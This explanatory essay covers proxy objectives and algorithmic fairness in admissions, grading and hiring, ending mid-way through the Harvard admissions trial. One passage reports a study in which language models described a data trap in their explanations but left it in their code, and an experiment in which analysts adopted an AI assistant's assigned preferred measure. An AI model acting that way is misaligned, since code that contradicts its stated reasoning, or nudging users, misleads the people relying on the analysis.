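# Turning a contested social goal into a formula: proxy objectives and the lessons of algorithmic fairness in grading and selection

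## What it means to turn a social goal into a score

A scoring rule is a fixed procedure that turns facts about a person into a number, a grade or a rank. Schools use scoring rules to award marks, universities use them to choose students, and employers and governments use them to decide who gets an interview or a benefit. Some are sums that a clerk could do on paper. Others are statistical models, such as the one England's exam regulator used to award grades in 2020, after the government cancelled exams during the pandemic. The people who commission a rule usually have a social goal in mind, such as rewarding merit or helping those in need. Someone has to translate that goal into numbers, and people who agree on how to word it often disagree about how to do this.

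Algorithmic fairness is the youngest of the fields that study such rules. Its researchers, mostly computer scientists, ask whether automated decisions treat groups of people fairly, and they have had to express as formulas what earlier writers left in prose. Much of what they encountered was already familiar to examiners and philosophers.

### A college with 100 places

Suppose a college has 100 places and 300 applicants, and its governors want to admit "the most deserving". They do not trust interviewers' impressions, so they must write down a rule, which requires them to make six choices.

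1. They choose a construct, meaning the thing they want to know or promote but cannot observe directly: "deserving" might mean able, or hard-working, or held back by circumstances.
2. They choose a target variable, the recorded outcome that the rule will try to predict, such as marks at the end of the first year.
3. They choose what to control for, which means deciding whether to compare an applicant with all 299 others or only with those who, say, went to similar schools.
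4. They choose a fairness criterion, a condition in numbers that the results must meet across groups, such as equal admission rates for rich and poor districts.
5. They choose weights and scales: how much an essay counts against an exam, and how to put marks from different exam boards on one footing.
6. They choose how much of the rule to publish, knowing that next year's applicants will read it.

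A college can also work backwards from the data it has. If it has only exam marks on file, marks become the target by default, and "deserving" comes to mean having high marks.

### Constructs and proxies

Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, brought the vocabulary of constructs from the social sciences into computer science. Their examples include socioeconomic status and teacher effectiveness. Neither can be measured directly, so people must infer them from recorded data. A measurable quantity that stands in for a construct is called a proxy. Income, for instance, is a common proxy for socioeconomic status, but it underestimates the status of a wealthy artist with low earnings.

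Even height, which people can measure directly, requires decisions about whether to count hair or shoes and whether standing height is the right quantity for someone who uses a wheelchair. Jacobs and Wallach also cite research on the heights people report on dating websites, which found that men and women both exaggerate, but men do so more often and by more. An analyst who treated those errors as random noise would get men's heights more wrong than women's. Such uneven error is worse for a scoring rule than random noise because it shifts one group's position relative to another's.

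Thomas (2019), in *The problem with metrics is a big problem for AI*, gives everyday cases in which nobody can do without proxies. A company counts clicks to learn what people like, and an authority counts arrests to learn about crime. The college's governors would still rely on proxies if they went back to interviews, because an interviewer infers merit from answers, manner and perhaps accent. These are also proxies, although nobody has listed them.

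A proxy can diverge from its construct at several points. *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?* (Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy, 2022) adapts a scheme by Hertweck and colleagues that follows a job applicant through four stages: potential to learn the job, acquired knowledge, a measurement of that knowledge (years spent in similar work), and a model's prediction (a future appraisal score). An applicant who took five years out to raise children may know as much as a rival with more years of experience, in which case years of experience mismeasure the applicant's knowledge. If an applicant never had the chance to learn the job, even a perfect test would show that they know less, and the employer would still have to decide whether to hire for knowledge or for potential.

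### Contested goals

Constructs tend to start out "vague and elusive", in the words of *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025), and researchers have to settle on one meaning before they can measure anything. This is often merely tedious, but for some words people disagree about which meaning to use.

Martin and Rosa are two of the 300 applicants. Martin scored 90 in the entrance exam and comes from a school where the average was 80. Rosa scored 84, comes from a school where the average was 62, and worked evenings in a shop. The governors can check and agree on all these facts and still disagree about who deserves the last place.

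The philosopher W. B. Gallie gave the standard account of such disputes in *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956). He began with the example of a picture. Two people who disagree about whether it is painted in oils can settle the matter by inspecting it, because they agree on what "painted in oils" means. But if they disagree about whether it is a work of art, they may already agree about every brushstroke, because their dispute is over how to use the term. Gallie called a concept essentially contested when its proper use "inevitably involves endless disputes" about what that use is. His examples included art and democracy.

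He set out conditions for belonging to this class. The word must be evaluative, so that applying it credits someone with a valued achievement. The achievement must have several parts. People must be able to rank the importance of those parts differently without absurdity, and changing circumstances must be able to alter what counts, in ways nobody can specify in advance. Finally, each party must know that others use the word differently and defend its own use against theirs. The condition about ranking bears most directly on scoring rules, because a formula expresses the importance of each part as a weight.

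Gallie imagined a championship in a game like skittles, where the title goes to the side that plays the game best. One team relies on the speed of its bowling, another on direction, and others on swerve or spin. There are no points, and each team's supporters try to win the others over. Gallie thought a quantitative system would be difficult, perhaps impossible, to apply here, because nobody could say whether one side's improvement in speed was a greater achievement than another's in direction when the two had faced different difficulties. A league could impose a points table anyway and have a champion every season, but fans of the losing styles would object that the league had merely picked a style.

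He also identified two main readings of social justice. In the first, a just arrangement gives people of merit their due. In the second, it secures a decent life for everyone who co-operates. Both sides in the governors' dispute can argue from merit. Martin's supporters point to his higher mark, and Rosa's can reply that she made more progress from a worse start. Rosa's supporters can also argue from need.

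The governors could replace "deserving" with two clearer words, "accomplished" for what Martin's side means and "enterprising" for what Rosa's side means, but they would still have one place to fill and the same decision to make. Gallie took seriously the objection that such disputes are only confusion over words. To separate a contested concept from a merely confused one, he added two more conditions. The rival uses must descend from a common model whose authority all sides accept, and the competition between them must plausibly help to sustain or develop what that model achieved. He admitted that art met the first condition only loosely, and "deserving" may not meet it at all. Jacobs and Wallach, who apply Gallie's label less strictly, count fairness itself as essentially contested, along with the "quality" of candidates that some computer scientists had assumed a program could simply observe.

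Gallie denied that there is a general principle for deciding which answer is best, but this does not mean that all answers are equally good. He held that an argument can have real force even for people it doesn't convince, and that a wavering person who changes sides because of it may be acting rationally.

### Two ways a formula can fail

A formula may measure an agreed goal badly. Jacobs and Wallach take an example from a Human Rights Watch report on Universal Credit, the British welfare benefit. The system calculated a claimant's monthly income by adding up the wages received in a one-month window, which opened when the person made the claim. If someone was paid £1,000 on 30 March and £1,000 on 29 April, both payments could fall inside one window. The system would then treat that person as earning £2,000 a month and cut the benefit, even though nobody disputed what a monthly wage is. Jacobs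 and Wallach suggest that the designers could have caught the error by checking whether the same claimant got the same figure whatever day the window opened.

The other failure occurs when the people who write the formula settle a disagreement about the goal without saying so. It is harder to spot because the arithmetic can be flawless. The higher-education site Wonkhe examined the published rules that more than 150 British universities use to turn marks into a class of degree, and found that identical marks lead to systematically different results. It traced the differences to rival ideas of what a degree represents. A university that counts mainly the final year certifies the standard a student reached by the end, while one that averages every year certifies the whole record, and more accurate marking would not remove that difference.

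Both failures can sit inside a single number. Suppose the governors decide to give some credit for doing better than one's schoolmates:

score = exam mark + *k* × (exam mark − school average)

Rosa is 22 marks above her school's average and Martin is 10 above his, so Rosa's score is 84 + 22*k* and Martin's is 90 + 10*k*. They tie when *k* is 0.5. Martin gets the place if *k* is lower, and Rosa gets it if *k* is higher.

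How to choose *k* depends on what the governors mean by "deserving". If they have agreed that it means "likely to earn high marks in the first year", a statistician can estimate *k* from the records of past students. A poor estimate is then a measurement problem, and more or better records will improve it. But if half the governors want to reward progress against the odds, first-year marks do not measure what they care about, however many records there are. A consultant who uses those marks to set *k* at 0.3 has sided with the other half, probably without noticing.

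One way to tell the failures apart is to ask whether the dispute would survive perfect data. Jacobs and Wallach make the same distinction, between disputes over how to measure one understanding of a thing and disputes over which understanding to adopt. They call the second kind debates about values and want people to conduct them as such, because debating in mathematical terms excludes many of the people the result will affect. The distinction isn't sharp, since Jacobs and Wallach also say that values enter into measurement, and they treat a measure's validity as a matter of degree. Better data can reduce measurement error, sometimes until it no longer matters, but no data will make a construct directly observable.

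### Goodhart's law

The discussion so far has left out how applicants respond to being scored. Alison Wolf, a British scholar of education, argues that people, unlike beams, react to being measured, especially when the result will affect their futures.

The best-known statement of the problem comes from central banking. Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, first presented *Problems of Monetary Management* in 1975 (Goodhart, 1984). He reviewed the troubled record of a new approach to monetary control that the British authorities had adopted in 1971, and remarked that a regularity seen in the statistics "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". In banking, officials notice that some measure of money moves with the economy and use it to guide policy. Financial institutions can easily devise new kinds of asset, as McIntyre (2000) notes in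 a short history of Goodhart's law, and business moves to assets outside the measure. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, stresses that the original regularity can be genuine and still depend on the institutions in force when the data were collected.

Donald Campbell, an American psychologist, reached a similar view of social statistics in the 1970s. He argued that the more heavily officials rely on an indicator for decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was meant to monitor. One of his cases was a teaching scheme in Texarkana that paid contractors according to pupils' gains on a test. The contractors taught the answers to particular test questions, which made the scores meaningless and took time away from other teaching.

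The popular wording came later, from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, following the accounting scholar Keith Hoskin. She wrote in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), an article on the auditing of British universities: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was the upper-second-class degree, which tells people apart less well the more everyone expects to get one.

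Strathern's sentence is stronger than Goodhart's, because Goodhart described a tendency and Strathern's "ceases" allows no exceptions. Taken literally, it implies that no exam students study for is a good measure, yet teachers set exams partly to make students study. Neither version specifies how quickly or how much a measure deteriorates. Goodhart has called his own "a throwaway line in a speech", according to Radix UK's *Big data*, and later writers have had to supply the detail. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), for example, separate several mechanisms in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*. Weerts and colleagues add that a fairness criterion is also a measure, so an institution that makes one a target cannot assume it will continue to indicate fairness.

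The management scholar Steven Kerr made a related point in a 1975 article on "the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B". He observed that universities hope professors will teach well but reward them almost entirely for research. Professors respond sensibly to that reward, which was tied to something other than teaching from the start, rather than to a good measure of teaching that later became unreliable.

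When Kerr called it "folly" to reward A while hoping for B, he assumed that the organisation wants B. Boettger and Greer (1994), in *On the Wisdom of Rewarding A While Hoping for B*, replied that organisations often have to serve two contradictory goals at once, and that a reward scheme at odds with the official aim can help them do so. This makes a mismatch between a score and a stated goal hard to interpret. If a college praises character in its prospectus but admits students on exam marks, it may have designed its rule badly, or its governors may never have agreed on the goal, with one side deciding what the prospectus said and the other choosing the formula.

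## Choosing what the score predicts or measures

People who disagree about a goal can still build a working model, because the software needs only a column of recorded outcomes to predict. Suppose a shop wants to hire a "good employee" and has three applicants. Its staff records suggest that Ana would be the most punctual, Ben would sell the most and Chloe would stay the longest. A model that predicts lateness ranks Ana first, one that predicts sales ranks Ben first, and one that predicts length of stay ranks Chloe first. All three models could be accurate, so whoever picks the target variable decides who gets the job, before anyone compares statistical methods.

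Each target also reflects things the employee doesn't control. Sales depend on the branch, and people leave sooner under a bad manager. If an employer trains a model on past selection decisions instead, the model learns the selectors' habits. Coston (2026) notes in *Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* that Amazon's recruiting algorithm penalised applications from women's colleges. St George's Medical School dropped an admissions algorithm that had learned from earlier decisions to screen out women and racial minorities.

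Some targets are future outcomes, like graduation, while others are present qualities, like how good an essay is. England's 2020 grading model had a more unusual target, the grade a pupil would probably have got if exams had taken place.

### A health programme that predicted cost

The best-documented case of a badly chosen target comes from American health care. Hospitals run programmes that give patients with complex needs extra help, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments, and use commercial software to decide whom to invite. *Dissecting Racial Bias in an Algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) drew on access that outside researchers rarely get to the inputs, scores and target of one such algorithm, together with the patients' later health records. The data covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary-care patients of a large academic hospital between 2013 and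 2015. Patients with scores in the top 3% qualified automatically, and the hospital referred those above the 55th percentile to their doctors for consideration.

Although the algorithm did not use race, Black patients at the cut-off for automatic entry had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions, compared with 3.8 for white patients. Black patients also had more severe high blood pressure and diabetes than white patients with the same score.

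The hospital wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the algorithm predicted how much each patient would cost. It predicted cost well, and at the median score Black patients cost $5,147 the following year and white patients $4,995. But Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poor transport, competing demands from work and children, distrust of doctors, and discrimination. Since the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, any model that predicted spending accurately would underrate Black patients' illness.

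Cost was a conventional choice. Saving money was part of the programme's purpose, insurers already had the records, and an industry evaluation assessed the ten most widely used algorithms by how well they predicted cost.

To find out how much the target mattered, the researchers trained three new models that differed only in the outcome they predicted. All three used the same patients and again left out race. "Avoidable cost" here means spending on emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the 3% of patients whom each model scored highest.

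| Target | Their share of all costs | Their share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients among them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Switching from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group. A team comparing the models on accuracy might have thought the choice unimportant, because each did reasonably well at finding both expensive patients and ill ones. The bigger change reported in the paper's abstract, from 17.7% to 46.5%, comes from a separate simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier white patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cut-off.

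Doctors' discretion did little to correct the scores. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. The figure would have been 18.3% if the hospital had enrolled people at random within each band of scores, and 26.9% if it had chosen those with the worst predicted health within each band.

The algorithm's manufacturer repeated the analysis on about 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. Working with the researchers, it then tried a target that combined predicted health with predicted cost, without changing the rest of the model. This cut the excess of chronic conditions among Black patients at a given score by 84%. A count of diagnosed conditions is still a proxy, because people with poor access to care may have illnesses that no doctor has diagnosed.

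Two of the researchers later generalized the lesson in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, whose title adapts Kerr's phrase about rewarding A while hoping for B. Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021) argue that algorithms trained on mismeasured proxies can reproduce racial bias and spread it at scale, in health care and other important social sectors. They consider this harder to detect than other kinds of algorithmic bias. The hospital case suggests that this is because routine checks compare predictions with the recorded target. The hospital algorithm's target was cost, and it passed that check.

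### Asking whether the target is valid

Checking the target itself requires testing whether it captures the intended construct, a property social scientists call construct validity. Jacobs and Wallach divide construct validity into seven kinds. Later work on bias and evaluation has taken these up, including *Gender Stereotype Reinforcement* (2020) and *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025).

A real case from education helps to tell them apart. Guerdan, Saxena and colleagues (2025), in *Measurement as Bricolage*, interviewed 15 data scientists, eight of whom worked in education and seven in health care. One had wanted to measure the "academic work ethic" of first-year college students, and reasoned that people who get better grades than their test scores suggest must be working hard:

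work ethic = actual grade average − grade average predicted from test scores

Suppose two students both average 3.0. If the model predicts 3.4 for one because of high test scores, that student gets −0.4. If it predicts 2.8 for the other, that student gets +0.2. The table applies the seven kinds of validity to this score.

| Kind of validity | Question | Applied to the work-ethic score |
|---|---|---|
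| Face | Does the measure look plausible? | Beating expectations sounds like a sign of effort. |
| Content | Does it cover every relevant part of the construct? | Effort outside class, such as caring for a relative, doesn't count. |
| Convergent | Does it agree with other measures of the same thing? | Teachers' ratings of diligence should roughly match it. |
| Discriminant | Does it pick up something else as well? | Test coaching raises expected grades, so coached students look lazier. |
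| Predictive | Does it predict outcomes related to the construct? | High scorers should be more likely to graduate. |
| Hypothesis | Does it fit what researchers already know about the construct? | If research links effort to hours of study, high scorers should study longer. |
| Consequential | What happens when people use it? | If colleges selected on it, applicants could gain by doing badly in the test. |

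The data scientist had respectable evidence that the score was predictive. Students with low predicted work ethic were more willing to copy homework, and the predictions matched who stayed on and graduated. But this evidence does not rule out the coaching problem, and a college that used the score to select students would create the problem in the last row.

It is debatable whether such checks would have caught the hospital's mistake. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that a conventional validity test would have found cost to be a reliable measure of how much care people use. That is right if the construct is use of care, but the hospital wanted to measure need. A convergent check comparing cost with chronic conditions, done separately for Black and white patients, would have revealed the gap between cost and need. The check works only if someone has first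 written down what the target is supposed to represent.

### A test for predicting the wrong thing

Coston has turned discriminant validity into a statistical test. The analyst names one or more permissible outcomes, which are reasonable proxies for the construct, and an impermissible one, such as race, which the model is not meant to predict. A sound model may still predict race to some extent, since race and success can be correlated in an unequal society, but it should predict the permissible outcomes better.

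The test takes a finished model and follows these steps:

1. Convert the model's scores into probabilities separately for each outcome, using people set aside for the purpose.
2. For each remaining person, calculate how far the prediction for each outcome was from the truth.
3. Rank the outcomes for that person from best predicted to worst.
4. Average the impermissible outcome's rank over everyone, and shuffle the outcomes many times to see whether chance could produce an average as poor.

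Coston tried this on American law-school records. The model used admission-test scores and undergraduate grades to predict whether a student would finish the first year above the median. The permissible outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender, which was the worst-predicted of the four outcomes for 45.7% of people and the best-predicted for only 2.4%. It failed for race, which was the best-predicted outcome for 91% of people. A version trained to hide race from its scores also failed.

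The racial make-up of the data accounts for part of this. About 93% of the people in it were white, so a forecast that gave everyone a 93% chance of being white would have a small error, about 0.25 on the scale Coston uses, without using any information about individuals. A forecast of who will finish above the median that also used no individual information would have an error of 0.69. Converting the scores into probabilities does not remove this difference. The difference may explain why the version trained to hide race failed, although its scores correlated less with race (0.10) than with first-year grades (0.16).

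Another of Coston's figures for the ordinary model avoids the difficulty. The model scored a randomly picked white student higher than a randomly picked non-white student about 89% of the time. It correctly ranked a student from above the median over one from below only 63% of the time, so the concern about race stands, at least for that model.

Coston treats a failed test as inconclusive, because the sample may be too small. A pass doesn't show that the target is a good one, since a model can predict a poor target better than it predicts race. If a model keeps failing, Coston advises reconsidering the target before adjusting the model.

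### How data scientists settle on a target

In textbooks, researchers define a construct, design a measure and then collect data. Data scientists usually start with data that somebody collected for another purpose. Passi and Barocas, who observed a corporate data science team for eighteen months, saw its members redefine their task repeatedly as they learned which data they could get and which outcomes they could predict. Guerdan and colleagues cite that work as the most detailed account of the process so far, and used their interviews to look for what drives it. They found five criteria for a target:

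- validity, or whether it captures the intended construct;
- predictive performance, or how closely predictions match recorded outcomes;
- simplicity, or how easily people can explain and maintain it;
- portability, or whether it will work in other places and institutions;
- resource requirements, or what it costs to set up and run.

Interviewees often compromised on validity to meet other criteria. One would not proceed with a project unless the model reached 0.7 on a standard accuracy measure, but interviewees had no similar cut-off for validity, which is harder to express as a single number. Another had built a measure of student "engagement" that combined several outcomes. Engineers and product managers distrusted it when it contradicted their belief that a new feature had worked, so the interviewee went back to a single outcome that they regarded as "hard data".

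When a target proved hard to predict, some data scientists replaced it. In the clearest example, a health care researcher who wanted to predict complications of diabetes began with heart disease, found it "quite hard to predict", and switched to kidney function. The new target was so closely related to measurements already in the data that the model may not have been predicting anything new. The researcher accepted this because the project was only meant to demonstrate a method, but would have worried more about it in a clinic.

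An admissions office could make the same swap without noticing. If first-year marks are easier to predict than whether an applicant "will contribute to college life", predicting marks will give higher accuracy, but the office will have changed its definition of a good student to fit the data it has. One interviewee who worked on university admissions suggested predicting whether a student's college grade average would exceed 3.0, because other teams had used that target.

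Borrowing an established measure can cause problems that only show up in use. A team building an essay-marking tool adopted the field's most prominent accuracy measure, and the resulting model almost never gave the top mark of six. Some students rewrote an essay 30 to 60 times trying to get a six. The team changed the measure so that a perfect score was possible.

Guerdan and colleagues conducted 15 interviews with people recruited through their own professional networks, so they cannot show how common these practices are. They also defend some of the improvisation. For example, a data scientist at a mathematics-tutoring company estimated pupils' reading ability from their work in an early lesson and checked the estimates against the few test scores available, which avoided using more class time for tests. The researchers suggest that teams set a minimum for each criterion before they begin,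 to stop standards slipping.

### Leaving the choice to a language model

Analysts increasingly ask language models to write this kind of analysis. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) tested how 11 models from OpenAI and Anthropic handle a common problem in which past decisions change the recorded outcomes. Suppose a college tutors new students who seem likely to fail, and most of them pass. A model trained on those results will rate similar students as likely to pass, and the college may stop offering them tutoring, even though the earlier students passed because of it. The college needs to predict how students would do without tutoring. One remedy is to train the model only on students who weren't tutored, provided the records include whatever influenced both who got tutoring and how they did.

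The researchers posed problems of this form in child welfare, health care and job training, using seven versions of the instructions, and collected 9,240 responses. Another language model graded the responses, and one of the researchers checked a sample by hand. When the instructions did not mention the trap, the six models tested in August never avoided it in child welfare or health care, but avoided it in 20% of job-training responses. Five newer models, tested in September, avoided it in 23% of responses in child welfare, 2% in health care and 78% in job training. Zhang and Coston suspect that the job-training figures are higher because economists have written so much about the dataset used there.

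Given only a plain description of how the decisions affected outcomes, the newer models got 448 of 450 responses right, while the older ones got between 51% and 57% right. With the target, the assumption and the procedure all spelled out, every group of models got at least 99% right.

Without that help, the newer models often described the problem in their explanation but left it in the code. This happened in 57% of child-welfare responses. Many of these responses carried a warning, but a warning helps only if the analyst reads it. Zhang and Coston also cite an experiment by Anthropic in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI assistant had been randomly assigned to favour.

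The study tests less than its title suggests. In the health-care problem, the researchers specified cost as the outcome, while acknowledging that it is an imperfect proxy for need. The results therefore show whether a language model can correct for past decisions once it has a target, but not whether it would have chosen need over cost.

### Whether better data would settle the matter

Some of these problems, though not all, come from poor records and will fade as records improve. The gap between need and cost is largely of this kind. The hospital already had diagnoses and laboratory results, and a target that included health removed most of the bias. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* later showed, on data from the same case, that a statistical tool could pick out the least biased of the three targets from a sample of just 1,024 patients. A little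 disagreement remains even here, because an insurer that wants to save money and a doctor who wants to treat the sickest patients might weight cost and health differently.

Merit is harder, as a panel marking admissions essays would discover. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, offer a way to separate its problems. They study the labels that people attach to examples when preparing data for machine learning, and begin with a model in which every example has one correct label:

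recorded label = true label + difficulty of the example + the labeller's habits + momentary noise

If the essay panel fits this description, better data will help. A second reading evens out the effects of tiredness, and training can correct a marker who is always harsh. But Chew and colleagues also allow for tasks in which different people have different true answers, and they provide a way to check which description better fits a set of labels. One marker may value originality while another values command of evidence, and both may mark with perfect consistency. Adding markers would then give a more exact average of the panel's opinions, but that average would change if the college appointed a different panel.

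Only one side of the disagreement among the college's governors is making a prediction, which adds to their difficulty. Those who think places should go to the applicants who will do best can compare their forecasts with later results, but no later outcome could test the view that a place should reward what an applicant has already overcome.

The governors could find out how much their disagreement affects who gets in by copying the hospital experiment. They would score the same 300 applicants once for each definition of merit and compare the lists. Some applicants would get in on every list, and the governors could then debate the rest individually.

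## Choosing which variables to control for

Whether the college's finished rule treats groups of applicants alike depends on which applicants the college compares. Suppose there are two groups, A and B, and that taking advanced maths at school greatly improves an applicant's chances of admission.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Share who took advanced maths | 60% | 30% |
| Admission rate with the course | 50% | 50% |
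| Admission rate without it | 20% | 20% |
| Overall admission rate | 38% | 29% |

Group A's overall rate is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 20% = 38%, and group B's, calculated the same way, is 29%, so the gap is nine points. A statistician who controls for advanced maths, comparing only applicants with the same maths record, will find no gap. Both results are correct. Controlling for a variable means treating the differences it accounts for as acceptable, at least for the question being asked. The college can therefore cite the absence of a gap after controlling for maths as proof of fairness only if it is also willing to defend the overall gap of nine points.

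Whether it can do so depends on facts that the admissions records don't show, such as why fewer people in group B took the course. If every school offered it and group B's pupils tended to prefer history, few people would blame the college. If group B's schools couldn't find a maths teacher, the college didn't cause the shortage, but its rule passes the effects on to applicants. And if most of the college's degrees don't need advanced maths, the governors should ask why the course counts for so much.

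### The Berkeley admissions figures

For autumn 1973, the University of California, Berkeley admitted about 44% of the 8,442 men who applied for graduate study and 35% of the 4,321 women. Each department chose its own students, so Bickel, Hammel and O'Connell (1975), in *Sex Bias in Graduate Admissions*, looked for the departments responsible for the gap. Of the 85 departments they could test, four admitted significantly fewer women than expected and six admitted significantly fewer men. After the researchers controlled for how hard each department was to get into, women had a small but statistically significant advantage.

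The figures for the six largest departments, which later became a standard textbook example, show how this can happen.

| Department | Men applying | Men admitted | Women applying | Women admitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 825 | 62% | 108 | 82% |
| B | 560 | 63% | 25 | 68% |
| C | 325 | 37% | 593 | 34% |
| D | 417 | 33% | 375 | 35% |
| E | 191 | 28% | 393 | 24% |
| F | 373 | 6% | 341 | 7% |
| All six | 2,691 | 45% | 1,835 | 30% |

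Just over half of these men, but only 7% of the women, applied to departments A and B, which admitted most of their applicants. Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox.

Bickel and colleagues concluded that the admissions committees seemed fair on the whole, but they also thought that women's upbringing and schooling had steered them away from subjects that required maths and towards crowded fields with less funding and poorer job prospects. People often leave out this second conclusion and say that the bias turned out to be an illusion. Controlling for department shows whether committees favoured men among their applicants. It can't show whether a department had put women off applying, or whether the university should have paid for more places in the subjects women wanted to study. The university can change the number of places, which a committee has to take as given.

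### Leaving a variable out and putting one in

The overall Berkeley figures are an example of omitted-variable bias. This bias arises when an analyst leaves out a variable that affects the outcome and differs between the groups, and so attributes that variable's effect to group membership.

The opposite mistake is included-variable bias, a term associated with the legal scholar Ian Ayres. Suppose the college's interviewers mark everyone in group B down by one grade, and the college admits people strictly by that grade. Among applicants with the same grade, both groups have the same chance of a place. An analyst who controls for the grade will find no discrimination, because it took place when the interviewers awarded the grades. Controlling for something irrelevant to the job or course, such as whether an applicant plays polo, can hide a disparity in the same way.

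A variable such as an interview grade may reflect both the interviewer's prejudice and real information about the applicant that appears nowhere else in the records. Leaving the grade out will then tend to overstate discrimination, and controlling for it will tend to understate it. The analyst can't avoid both errors without some way of separating the information from the prejudice.

Jung, Corbett-Davies and colleagues (2018), in *Omitted and Included Variable Bias in Tests for Disparate Impact*, proposed a partial remedy. The analyst uses all the available information to estimate how well each person would do on the outcome that matters, then compares people with the same estimate. Advanced maths would count only as far as it predicts, say, first-year marks. If the college gave the course more weight than that, group B would still appear disadvantaged. This makes the choice of controls less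 arbitrary, but the result is only as defensible as the chosen outcome, which people may also dispute.

### Marking some causal paths as unfair

Researchers in algorithmic fairness have tried to settle the choice of controls by drawing a diagram of what causes what. The best-known proposal is counterfactual fairness, from Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017). A decision is fair to a person, on this definition, if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another group. In symbols:

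P(Ŷ<sub>A←a</sub>(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ<sub>A←a′</sub>(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

Here A is the person's group, X is everything else on record, Ŷ is the rule's output, and U stands for background causes that don't depend on the group. An analyst estimates U from the record, changes the group from a to a′, recalculates everything that the group affects, and runs the rule again. The easiest way to satisfy the definition is to use only information that the group does not affect.

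Kusner and colleagues tried this on American law-school records. They assumed that race, sex and an unobserved quantity they called knowledge all influence test scores and grades. They then estimated each student's knowledge and predicted first-year marks from that estimate alone. The typical error was 0.93, compared with 0.87 for a model that used everything.

In the maths example, counterfactual fairness would stop the college from using the course directly if belonging to group B made people less likely to take it, for whatever reason. Many people would find that too strict. A later approach, path-specific fairness, lets the analyst label each route from group to outcome as fair or unfair. The college could label "group B → school without a maths teacher → no course → rejection" unfair and correct for it, but label "group B → preference for history → no course → rejection" fair and make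 no correction.

In *Disparate Causes, pt. II* (2019), an essay in Phenomenal World, the philosopher Lily Hu works through an example of this correction. Jamal is a Black pupil with a grade average of 3.7 at a mostly Black high school. To check whether an employer treated him fairly, the analyst has to decide what he would have been like if he were white. He might attend the same school and still have a 3.7. He might have a 3.9 there, if the analyst adds the school's average gap between Black and white pupils. Or he might attend the mostly white school nearby and have a 3.82, after an adjustment for the national gap. Both gaps are real statistics, and the causal diagram doesn't show which to use. Hu argues that people choose by asking which result seems fair. If so, the causal calculation adds little to a judgement they had already made.

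The objection is strongest when the correction needs a number that nobody can observe. The labels alone can still be useful, because a college has to state its position when it marks "school without a maths teacher" as fair or unfair.

### The Harvard trial

A thoroughly documented dispute over controls took place in a Boston courtroom in 2018. Students for Fair Admissions, a group opposed to the use of race in admissions, had accused Harvard of penalising Asian American applicants. The plaintiffs hired the economist Peter Arcidiacono of Duke University, and Harvard hired the economist David Card of the University of California, Berkeley. They analysed the same six years of applicant records and reached opposite conclusions. Judge Allison Burroughs ruled for Harvard in 2019, but the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions in 2023.

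*Asian American Discrimination in Harvard Admissions* (Arcidiacono, Kinsler and Ransom, 2020) presents the plaintiffs' side of the analysis. Arcidiacono had been the plaintiffs' expert witness and Kinsler a consultant to them. The paper concentrates on what it calls typical applicants, a group that excludes recruited athletes, children of alumni or staff, and people on a list of special interest to the dean or director. Among typical applicants, Harvard admitted 5.13% of Asian Americans and 4.89% of white applicants.

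In this case, the disparity appeared only after the analysts added controls. Asian American applicants had better grades and test scores on average. Among typical applicants in the top tenth academically, Harvard admitted 12.7% of Asian Americans and 15.3% of white applicants. The court had to decide whether something else about the applicants explained why stronger academic records had not led to more places.

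Both experts used logistic regression, which estimates how each recorded characteristic changes the odds of admission when the others stay the same. They summarised the results as the average effect, in percentage points, of being Asian American rather than white. Arcidiacono's preferred estimate was −1.02. Since the admission rate for the Asian American applicants in the model was about 5%, removing the penalty would have raised their chances by about a fifth. The effect was larger for people near the borderline. For example, an Asian American man from a family that was not poor, with a 25% chance of admission, would have had a 35% chance if Harvard had treated him as white. Card's preferred estimate was small and not statistically significant, meaning that chance alone could easily have produced it. It was slightly positive in three of the six years.

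### The personal rating

Much of the difference between the two estimates came from one variable, the personal rating. Harvard's admissions officers rated applicants on academic work, extracurricular activities, athletics and personal qualities, with 1 as the best mark. The personal rating was meant to cover traits such as courage, kindness and likeability, but Harvard's director of admissions said in a deposition that the guidelines for it were "not terribly helpful". Officers gave a personal rating of 2 or better to 21.3% of typical white applicants and 17.6% of typical Asian American applicants.

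Arcidiacono left the rating out on the ground that race had influenced it. Arcidiacono and colleagues give several reasons:

- On the recorded characteristics that predict a good personal rating, Asian Americans did slightly better than white applicants, yet their ratings were lower.
- Alumni who interviewed applicants in person gave high personal ratings to the two groups equally often (50.3% and 49.9%).
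- Among applicants of similar academic strength, African Americans had the best personal ratings, followed by Hispanic, white and Asian American applicants. The overall rating followed the same order, and Harvard acknowledged that officers considered race when they gave that one.

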